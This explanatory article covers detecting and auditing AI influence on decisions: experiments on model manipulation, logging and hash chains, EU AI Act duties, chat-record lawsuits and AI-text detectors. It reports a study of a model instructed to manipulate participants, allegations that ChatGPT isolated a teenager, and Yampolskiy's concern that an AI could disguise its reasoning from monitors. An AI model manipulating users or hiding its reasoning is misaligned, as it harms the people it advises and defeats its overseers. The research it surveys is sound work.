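# Detecting and Auditing AI Influence on Human Decisions, and the Argument That Some AI Cannot Be Monitored

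## What it means to detect AI influence on a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots now advise people about money, health and politics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier. Detecting AI influence means establishing whether such a system changed what somebody believed or did. A related problem is monitoring AI systems closely enough to foresee harm. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no one can do this reliably once the systems are advanced enough.

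To see what detecting AI influence involves, suppose that Ruth starts a new job and has to choose between two pension funds. One holds mostly government bonds and grows slowly, while the other holds mostly shares and might do much better or much worse. She asks a chatbot which to take, reads its answer, and picks the shares fund on the pension company's website. Two years later the fund has lost a fifth of its value, and Ruth complains that she chose it because of the chatbot's answer.

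Her complaint combines four separate questions: whether she used an AI, what it said, whether she noticed that it was steering her, and whether she would have chosen differently without it.

### Four questions about one choice

The pension company's record of Ruth's choice contains her name, a date and the name of a fund. It would look the same if she had consulted her brother or tossed a coin. If her browser history shows that a chatbot was open ten minutes before she chose, we can be fairly confident that she used an AI, but we can't tell what it said or whether she asked about her pension. Nobody can recover any answer it gave her by asking it the pension question today, because the model may have changed since then, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

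Suppose Ruth now produces the saved conversation. The chatbot called the shares fund the obvious choice for someone her age, quoted its returns over the ten best years, and mentioned the risk in half a sentence near the end. Anyone who reads the transcript can see that the answer was slanted toward the fund, but the transcript doesn't show whether Ruth noticed this at the time.

Perhaps she did. She remembers thinking that the AI seemed to favour shares oddly strongly, but it is unclear whether this influenced her. She may have already favoured shares because her brother had done well out of them, and only wanted confirmation. People often recognise an advertisement as a sales pitch and buy the product anyway, sometimes for unrelated reasons.

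So the answer to the last question determines whether there was any influence in the strict sense, meaning a change in a person's belief or decision that would not have happened without the AI system. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the system, and no record contains Ruth's counterfactual choice because she never made it.

An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how much we can still not know about the effect of an AI's words when we know the words themselves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In one task, similar to Ruth's, participants divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 for the Americans) between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read six cards with arguments for one fund. The others talked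 for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model the researchers had instructed to argue for one fund. With some of these participants, the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. With the rest, it had the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. Everyone then divided the sum again. In both conversation groups, people switched to the fund they had initially disfavoured more often than the card readers did.

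In a parallel task about public policy, the researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. These cues appeared in 30.3% of its responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with a lower chance of change, though the researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. Another language model identified the cues, and its mistakes could obscure a real link. Still, marking every manipulative sentence in a full transcript would be a poor way to tell whether the reader had changed their mind.

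Akbulut and colleagues could measure an effect because they asked people for their preference before the conversation and randomly assigned them to the conversation or the cards, neither of which happened in Ruth's case. The effect they measured is on groups. Some card readers also changed their minds, so nobody can tell whether a particular participant who switched funds after talking to the model would also have switched after reading the cards.

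Anyone who claims that an AI influenced a decision also has to state what the person would have done or read without it. In these studies, the alternative was reading slanted cards. In the health task, where people chose between two fictitious food supplements, those who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to harden their initial preference than those who read the cards. The same conversation might have hardened it compared with reading nothing, but the studies had no group that received nothing. Without a chatbot, Ruth might have read the pension company's leaflet, called her brother, or done nothing and ended up in the scheme's default fund. If the leaflet also favoured shares, the chatbot may have changed nothing compared with the leaflet but a good deal compared with the default.

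### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence in this sense can be helpful. If the chatbot had correctly told Ruth that the bond fund charged three times the fees, and she had chosen shares for that reason, it would have both influenced and helped her.

Persuasion is an effort to change what someone believes or does, and it has no influence if it fails. Influence can also happen without persuasion, as when a chatbot accidentally leaves a third fund out of its answer and the customer never considers it. Rational persuasion gives the person facts and reasons to weigh. Manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options. The philosopher Patrick Todd, in *Manipulation*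 (2013), likewise places manipulation beside coercion and rational persuasion as one of many ways to influence behaviour.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On their view, Ruth's memory of an oddly keen chatbot would count strongly against calling it manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, even though they are hard to miss. One reply is that the manipulator hides the intention and not the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) make a weaker claim that is more useful to an investigator, which is that covertness is a good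 proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleads. A hidden slant is then a reason to look harder, but influence can be manipulative even when it is open.

Intention is a separate problem when the adviser is a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The first two concern why the advice was given. If the firm that runs Ruth's chatbot earns a commission on the shares fund, it has an incentive to steer her, but her transcript may not show it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several candidates for whose intent counts, including the designers, the product or service, and the user. Another option is to drop intention and ask what effect was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

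Proving manipulation therefore requires more than proving influence. It takes facts about the method, and on many accounts about the aim, which the counterfactual does not provide. But it does not require showing that the manipulation succeeded. Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, which they call process harm, and count a damaging change of belief or behaviour separately as outcome harm. The law may still require evidence of the outcome. They read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator who had Ruth's transcript and proof of the commission would still have to show what the advice did, or was likely to do.

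### The claim that AI leaves no visible markers

In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) observes that AI algorithms run "invisibly, leaving no obvious visible markers". A pessimistic view of how much anyone can find out about AI influence on a decision starts from this observation, but Mittelsteadt was writing about arms control. He asked how inspectors could establish whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and, if so, which of its functions the AI could control, especially the use of force.

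Mittelsteadt lists three obstacles to such inspections: complexity, invisibility and secrecy. The code is long, and machine learning produces programs that even talented engineers cannot decipher, so an inspector with full access may still not understand the software. AI is also hard to see, because no standard set of parts identifies an AI system and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a person or a program controls a given function. Finally, because states and companies compete, they guard their algorithms and have strong reasons not to disclose which of their systems use AI, let alone open them to inspectors. Despite these obstacles, most of Mittelsteadt's report proposes ways to inspect hardware and software for evidence that is not visible from the outside.

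The three obstacles look different when the AI gives advice. An inspector examining a drone wants to know whether a human or a program decides to fire, and finding an AI in control of the weapons answers that question. In Ruth's case, everyone agrees that she chose the fund herself, but they dispute what influenced her. Finding a chatbot on her phone shows only that she could have used it.

The chatbot's computations are as invisible as the drone's, but its advice has to reach Ruth as words, which she can see, copy and keep. This makes persuasion by chatbot easier to inspect than a weapon. Its effect is harder to inspect, because her brother's success with shares, the leaflet and her own hopes may also have influenced her, and nobody can tell from her final choice which of these tipped it. Complexity matters less when the question is what the chatbot said, because anyone can read a transcript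 without understanding the program. It still matters when somebody asks why the chatbot favoured shares, or whether it favours them with every customer. Secrecy remains an obstacle, but it now protects a company's records and a customer's privacy instead of military secrets.

Something like the invisibility problem already limits what researchers can say about AI persuasion in general. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a short legal summary of that report, relays its finding that there is still little evidence that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale. It adds that such content is hard to detect in practice, which makes evidence difficult to gather. This difficulty makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the manipulation is happening. Experiments fill only part of the gap. The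 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that ethical concerns make realistic tests of manipulation difficult, and Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes of their tests low for the same reason.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Ruth's complaint is about a decision already made, so investigating it requires a trace, which is any evidence left behind that a person used an AI or that the AI had an effect. Her browser history, her memory of the conversation, and a sudden shift towards shares among thousands of customers are all traces. A log is the most orderly kind of trace, a stored record of an AI system's inputs and outputs, their times, and the system's version. An audit is an examination of a system or its records by someone who did not run the system, usually after people have used it.

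The company behind the chatbot has a different worry. It wants to find out, before customers lose money, whether the next version will push them towards unsuitable funds. Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a system to catch harmful behaviour as it happens or to foresee it. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, is mainly concerned with foresight. He counts a system as monitorable to the extent that people can predict its advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and intervene before they occur.

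An auditor can sometimes detect AI influence that nobody predicted. Suppose an update makes the pension chatbot recommend shares much more strongly, and no test revealed this beforehand. If the company logged each conversation with the version that produced it, an auditor can find the change by comparing the advice before and after the update. Influence can also be predictable in general but hard to detect in a particular case. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues give a developer good reason to expect that Gemini 3 Pro, under instructions like theirs, can shift how people divide money between funds. But that forecast does little to establish whether the model influenced a particular customer whose conversation nobody kept.

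Yampolskiy allows for examining an AI system after the fact. Among partial remedies, he recommends a comprehensive log of the system's thoughts and actions from its creation onwards. He also quotes an essay on "cognitive steganography", the possibility that an AI system might disguise its reasoning from the tools its programmers use to read it. According to the essay, programmers who can reproduce the system's earlier state exactly could go back with better tools and look for an intention to hide that had formed months before, a second attempt that isn't possible with a forecast. He does remark that it may become impossible in practice to trace an AI's output to a particular human decision maker, and that audit trails may not always be discernible, but he cites other work for this and does not argue it at length.

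People may therefore fail to foresee a harm but still be able to reconstruct how it happened, or the reverse. Both failures can still have the same cause. A system that learned to disguise its reasoning would mislead the people monitoring it and also leave a misleading log for the auditor. The auditor will have a log only if someone decided to keep one before a complaint arose.

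## What records AI use leaves and who holds them

Several parties may hold pieces of Ruth's conversation with the chatbot, and possibly none holds all of it. We can work out what an investigator could still recover two years later by following her question from the moment she types it.

### One request, step by step

Ruth opens the chatbot in her phone's browser and asks which of the two funds to take. The browser stores the page's address and the time. Chrome keeps this history on the device for about 90 days unless she clears it sooner. If she takes a screenshot or pastes the answer into an email, she can keep that copy as long as she wants. Her internet provider can see that her phone contacted the chatbot company, but encryption hides the text.

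The company's server receives her question along with her account name, the time and a network address. The company usually stores the conversation so that she can return to it, and may separately store the scores its safety filters gave each message. Company policy mostly determines how long these records are kept. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to keep a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it and then erase it within 30 days, except where security or the law required otherwise. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally have deleted. The order applied until late September, so a chat deleted in June may have been kept longer than one deleted in December.

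If Ruth had instead used a chat window on the pension company's website, running on a rented model, the pension company and the model's provider could both hold records of the conversation, with different rules for deleting them.

Before the model processes Ruth's question, the server puts other text in front of it. This includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on tone, forbidden subjects and perhaps which products to mention. Many services also insert notes from earlier conversations, for instance that Ruth is 34 and worries about money. She normally sees none of this text, and a transcript exported from her account will typically contain only her messages and the answers. Anyone investigating whether the commission on the shares fund influenced the answer would want to check this text first. An instruction to recommend a partner's funds would be strong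 evidence that it did, but an investigator could find it only if the company had kept the version in use that day.

The chatbot may also search the web and add passages from the pages it finds to the model's input. The saved conversation might include links to those pages, but two years later the fund's page will show different returns. An investigator needs the passages as the server retrieved them. A public web archive might have a copy of the page, though perhaps from another week.

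The model name on Ruth's screen can refer to several models, because companies update a model without renaming it, send easy questions to a smaller one, and retire old versions. A useful log also has to identify the exact weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model, and somebody must still have those weights. With a hosted chatbot, usually only the company has them.

The last step involves chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "I would choose the", the probabilities are 0.6 for "shares", 0.3 for "bonds" and 0.1 for "cheaper". Ruth gets "shares", but four in ten people who sent exactly the same input would get something else. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance matters. The software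 divides each token's raw score z(i) by T before converting the scores to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If the figures above are for T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "shares" from 0.6 to about 0.78. To repeat Ruth's draw, an investigator needs the temperature and the seed, which is the number used to start the random number generator.

Even then the answer may differ, because computers round numbers and so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A busy server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny difference occasionally changes which one is chosen, and everything after that token can differ too.

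A saved copy of the answer is enough to show what Ruth read. Investigators need to rerun the chatbot for harder questions, such as whether it would have recommended shares without the line about the partner's funds. They need the weights, the hidden instructions, the retrieved passages and the settings, but not the seed, because they can run the request several hundred times with the line and several hundred times without it, and compare how often each version recommends shares.

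### A private computer and a page made for one view

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If Ruth had run one on her own laptop, she could have kept everything on the list above, and nobody could have changed the model without her knowledge. Years later, on the same machine with the same software, she would have a good chance of getting the identical answer. But no company would hold a copy of the conversation, and the website that supplied the weights could show at most that someone had downloaded them. If she deleted the files and the program's history, an investigator would have only what forensic software could recover from the disk. Running a model locally therefore suits a complainant who wants to preserve evidence, but also an official who wants to hide that an AI wrote a decision.

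With a search page or a social media feed, by contrast, the company can keep a full record of what it showed, while the user normally has none. When Ruth searches for advice on pensions, software ranks the results at that moment and may use her location, her past clicks and the advertisements available. Her browser history contains the address of the search but not the results, and the same search a day later may produce a different list.

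The American psychologist Robert Epstein calls search results, search suggestions and news feeds "ephemeral". In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2019, he argued that they appear briefly, affect people and vanish without leaving a paper trail for the authorities to follow. This is true for outsiders, but the companies can log what they displayed, and must keep some records of it to bill advertisers. Outsiders see those records only if the company agrees or a law gives researchers access.

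Epstein's remedy is to have volunteers install software that saves each results page as it appears and sends it to a central archive. He keeps their identities secret so that the company cannot show them cleaned-up results. Before the 2016 US presidential election he had 95 volunteers, whose computers saved more than 13,000 searches. Raters judged whether the linked pages favoured Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, and Epstein compared the slant at different positions in the ranking. He has since expanded the panel to thousands of voters across the United States.

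He also told the senators that bias in Google's results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Clinton, and this claim drew most of the criticism. Epstein estimated the number by combining the slant in the saved pages with the effects he had measured in laboratory experiments, where participants saw rankings arranged to favour one candidate. Critics objected that 95 volunteers, of whom only 21 were undecided voters, could not support a national estimate. Google denied that it had ever re-ranked results to sway voters. A slant in the results doesn't prove that it did, because a neutral algorithm might also put pro-Clinton pages higher if more people linked to them.

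The archive is useful even to someone who rejects the vote estimate. It preserves what the volunteers' screens displayed, which is more than anyone else outside the company has. But it is only a sample of views, so it can't establish what Ruth saw unless she was on the panel.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Even if a company has a log of Ruth's conversation, she may wonder whether it altered the log after she complained. A technique called hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any text into a short fixed-length value. Changing one letter of the text produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chained log, each new value depends on the previous value as well as on the new record:

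h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Suppose a log has an agreed starting value, h(0), and three records: Ruth's question, the chatbot's recommendation of the shares fund, and her follow-up question about fees. Their hash values are 3fa, b07 and 91c (real ones are much longer). If an employee later changes "shares" to "bonds" in record 2, h(2) changes from b07 to, say, e52. Since h(3) is computed from h(2), it changes too, even though nobody edited record 3. In a longer log, every hash value after that would also change.

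The employee could recalculate all the later values and produce a new chain that is consistent, so someone outside the company has to hold an earlier value. If the company had published 91c that evening, or sent it to Ruth or a regulator, the new chain would not match it.

The chain can't reveal that a record was never written. If the software skips the recommendation and goes straight from Ruth's first question to her second, then h(2) = H(h(1), her question about fees), and the chain is valid with two records. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the skipped one never received a number. The chain also can't reveal that a record was false when the software wrote it. If the chatbot gives Ruth a signed receipt with every answer, she can detect an omission by demanding the record that matches her receipt. Otherwise an auditor has to compare the log with an independent source, such as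 billing data or her browser history.

The company can delete conversations for privacy and still keep a tamper-evident record. It can store each conversation outside the chain and put in the chain only a hash of the conversation mixed with a random number, so that nobody can guess the text. After the company deletes the conversation, the chain still reveals tampering, and if Ruth has kept her own copy and the random number, she can prove that her copy matches the hash.

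### Chat records in public and in court

In January 2025 the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, writing for *New Scientist*, asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The department's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records a request for the full history, as exported from Kyle's account. The department refused on 11 February because, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025), the history would include personal conversations. London Freelance's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* reports that the department agreed once Stokel-Walker had narrowed the request to queries made "in an official capacity".

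The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports that Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would bring him the largest audience, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The answers also became public. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave him a ten-point list of barriers to small businesses.

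Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, notes that *New Scientist* believed this to be the first test anywhere of whether freedom of information law covers chatbot conversations. Earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories had failed. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that, according to an earlier ruling, a search doesn't produce new information, whereas a chatbot writes an answer. London Freelance sees the release as a precedent for treating a chat with a machine like an email to a person. That may be too strong, because one department's decision to release something doesn't bind other departments as a court ruling could. Still, lawyers quoted by the Law Society of Ireland think Irish law could also cover officials' use of such tools.

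The narrower request also meant that someone had to separate Kyle's official queries from his private ones, and outsiders can't check how well they did it. The released records also don't show whether the ten-point list affected any policy. Kyle's officials may have given him the same points.

The same gap has much graver consequences in wrongful-death suits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, among other claims. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), it quotes several of the conversations and alleges that the chatbot drew Adam away from people who could have supported him. Fortune (2025) also reports the allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations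 were but did not end them. Proving this would take more than the transcripts on his phone, such as scores from the company's safety filters or staff testimony about what the filters did.

OpenAI relies on the conversations too. In its November 2025 answer, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes, the company argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Both sides have a detailed record of what the chatbot wrote, but they disagree about whether Adam would have lived without the chatbot. A complete log at least lets a jury read the quoted passages in context. It can also reveal risks that existed before someone used the chatbot, though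 the chatbot may still have made things worse.

Families don't always have the chat log. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, report that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued the two companies after a former technology worker who had used ChatGPT killed her in a murder-suicide. The conversations were in someone else's account, so her family could not open them on her phone, and her estate complained that OpenAI had declined to give it the full chat history. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause one wrongful-death case against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The Raines filed their separate suit in a California state court.

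### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

Most of the records in these cases existed because a company found it useful to keep them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many police tasks, and AI used as a safety component in certain products.

Three articles cover these records. Article 12 concerns the design of the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks or substantial modifications and monitor the system once it is in use. The article doesn't generally require a copy of every input and output, and it doesn't mention tamper-evident storage. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the log must include the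 start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not include faces that produced no match, which would make a missed match hard to investigate.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep these logs for at least six months where it controls them. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, and requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose. Both articles let other EU or national law, especially data protection law, set a different period. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. This answers the first of Ruth's four questions, whether anyone used an AI.

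Ruth would gain little, because the high-risk list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not a general chatbot that someone asks about pensions. She also complained after two years, so even if the list did cover such a chatbot, a company that kept its logs only for the minimum six months would already have deleted them.

The duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The regulation does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product-related systems may be exempt from some requirements,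 possibly including Articles 12 and 19, because other EU safety laws already give equivalent protection.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is also exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the logging duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

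For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the regulation also lets the Office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess whether the company obeys the Act. This power could matter more to an investigator than the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the logs may be deleted after six months, so it will often have to issue the order well before it knows whether it has a case.

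### Secret records in government

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These duties therefore do not apply to some of the most consequential AI advice, and records of that advice are usually secret.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Use of the system surged over the same period, according to US Defense Department figures. The public therefore has fairly good evidence that AI played a part in the campaign as a whole, but lacks the records that would connect the system's output to a particular strike. Without those records, critics who blame civilian deaths on over-reliance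 on AI can't check their claim.

Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why a user may be unable to understand an AI system's output. Some are technical, such as a model that leaves no readable reasoning, or a chain of sensors and software that interact in complicated ways. Others, such as classification, trade secrecy, missing documentation and lack of time, are at least partly choices. A military that can't explain why a model flagged a building can still store the image, the model version, the recommendation and the name of the officer who approved it. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they meet several conditions, including requiring this kind of traceability.

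An essay in Just Security calls the combination of opaque software and classified decisions a "double black box". The officials inside can't fully see how the AI reached its recommendation, while Congress, the courts and the public struggle to see what the officials did with it. A classified log could be more complete than anything Ruth's chatbot company keeps, but few people are allowed to read it, and they may lack the technical staff to make sense of it. The essay suggests a law requiring the executive to report its national security uses of AI to Congress, and a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Other possible checks it names are inspectors general, government lawyers, whistleblowers, allied governments and technology companies, some of which have access that the public lacks.

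Decisions to start a war pose a further difficulty because AI can influence them well before the final briefing. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, note that AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence analysis. They expect it to contribute more directly soon, mostly through systems that give predictions or recommendations to human leaders. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, describe how one system can detect vehicles in an image, another can find patterns in troop movements, and a third can propose scenarios and responses. The two-page summary that a president reads may contain no sign that software produced its main premise. A log of the final briefing would then be of little use without the logs from the earlier stages.

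Müller and colleagues argue that such advice is also nearly impossible to prove wrong afterwards. A military can eventually discover that its code has been broken, because the enemy acts on the messages it reads. But if an AI system interprets troop movements as preparation for an attack and the government strikes first, nobody can observe whether the attack would have come. This seems right for advice that leaders follow, but less so for advice they ignore. If the system predicts an invasion within ten days and the government waits, it can check the prediction once the ten days have passed. An oversight body could therefore learn something about the system's reliability from warnings that nobody acted on, if the military logged those too.

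## Telling from a text whether an AI helped write it

Suppose the pension company rejects Ruth's complaint in a two-page letter. The letter is fluent and strangely general, and she suspects that a chatbot wrote it. The company has no log, or won't release one, so she has only the letter. Her suspicion alone is weak evidence. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which readers told AI text from human text barely better than by guessing.

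### How a detector scores a text

One kind of detector measures how predictable the letter is. It runs the letter through a language model and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Chatbots mostly choose likely tokens, so their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. The usual measure is perplexity, where p(i) is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens:

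perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(i))

If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.8. If they have probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.2, it is 10, which suggests a human author. A real detector averages over hundreds of tokens, but formal letters are still hard to classify because people write "we regret to inform you" as predictably as chatbots do.

Other detectors, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, use a trained neural network. Developers train it on many texts they know were written by humans or by AI, until it can tell the two apart. The network gives each new text a score, and the detector flags the text if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

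A detector's score is easy to misread. If a detector labels Ruth's letter "98% AI-generated", she might take this as the probability that an AI wrote it. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that it could also mean the probability that the author used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a regulator runs a detector on 1,000 letters, of which chatbots wrote 100. The detector catches 90% of the AI letters and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 90 AI letters and 45 human letters, so one flag in three is false, even though it classifies 94.5% of the letters correctly. If chatbots had written only 10 of the 1,000, it would flag 9 of those and about 50 human letters, so more than four flags in five would be false.

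For some writers, the rate of false flags was once much higher than 5%. In 2023, Weixin Liang, who also led the study cited above, and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. According to Schnell, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

Detectors have improved much since then. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models. A sample of 200 human texts can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 1%, but other tests also found low rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labelled essays as AI when applicants had submitted them before ChatGPT existed. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that general-purpose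 language models can also detect AI text, with false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 human documents.

The results are less clear for text that a person wrote and an AI edited. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false-flag rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them. After an AI lightly edited the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

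Whether those flags are errors depends on what counts as AI text. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI text, including a set in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram's label requires more editing than that. A flag on Ruth's letter might mean only that a clerk wrote it and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

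Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and another detector, Binoculars-Falcon, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, so any flag was almost certainly wrong. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If the regulator acted only on letters that both detectors flagged, and error rates were the same for letters as for web pages, about 3 of the 900 human letters would be wrongly flagged instead of 45. A second detector is less useful for finding AI letters that the first missed, because AI texts that are hard for one detector to catch tend to be hard for the other.

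### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the developer puts into a model's text, so testing for it doesn't rely on how chatbots happen to write. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential scheme. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to seed a random number generator, which marks part of the vocabulary, say half, as green. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The green list changes throughout the text, so a reader notices nothing odd.

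Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count how many tokens in a text are green. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test, where T is the number of tokens, s is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens in an unmarked 200-token letter should be green. If Ruth's letter has 140, z is 5.7, and fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked letters of that length would have at least that many by chance. A 20-token note with the same proportion has 14 green tokens and a z of only 1.8. About one in 17 unmarked notes of that length would have at least 14.

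These odds assume that each token in unmarked text has an independent chance of being green. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) tested this assumption on 4,000 unmarked texts and found that the scores did not quite follow the expected curve, because word patterns in real text correlate with the green lists. Marked texts still scored clearly higher. An examiner should therefore set the threshold by testing real unmarked letters, and treat "one in a hundred million" as a rough figure.

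Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the watermark influences the model's choice between words that are about equally likely, which leaves a pattern that a detector can test for. Nature Asia's summary of the research paper describes one mode that strengthens the watermark but slightly lowers quality, and another that preserves quality. The researchers compared about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in the second mode.

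Google DeepMind (2024) concedes that its SynthID watermark "isn't a silver bullet". A positive test gives Ruth strong evidence that Gemini produced the wording, but if the test is negative, a chatbot without that watermark could still have written the letter. The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, such as when it quotes a regulation.

### A limit on every detector

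Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the difference between AI text and human text limits how well any detector can perform. They measure this difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap any test could achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

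If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts is 0.2, a detector that flags 5% of human texts can catch at most 25% of AI texts, a gap of 20 percentage points. Applying the same 20-point limit at every threshold gives an upper bound on the detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

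AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank almost one pair in three wrongly. To catch over 90% of AI texts while flagging under 1% of human ones, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

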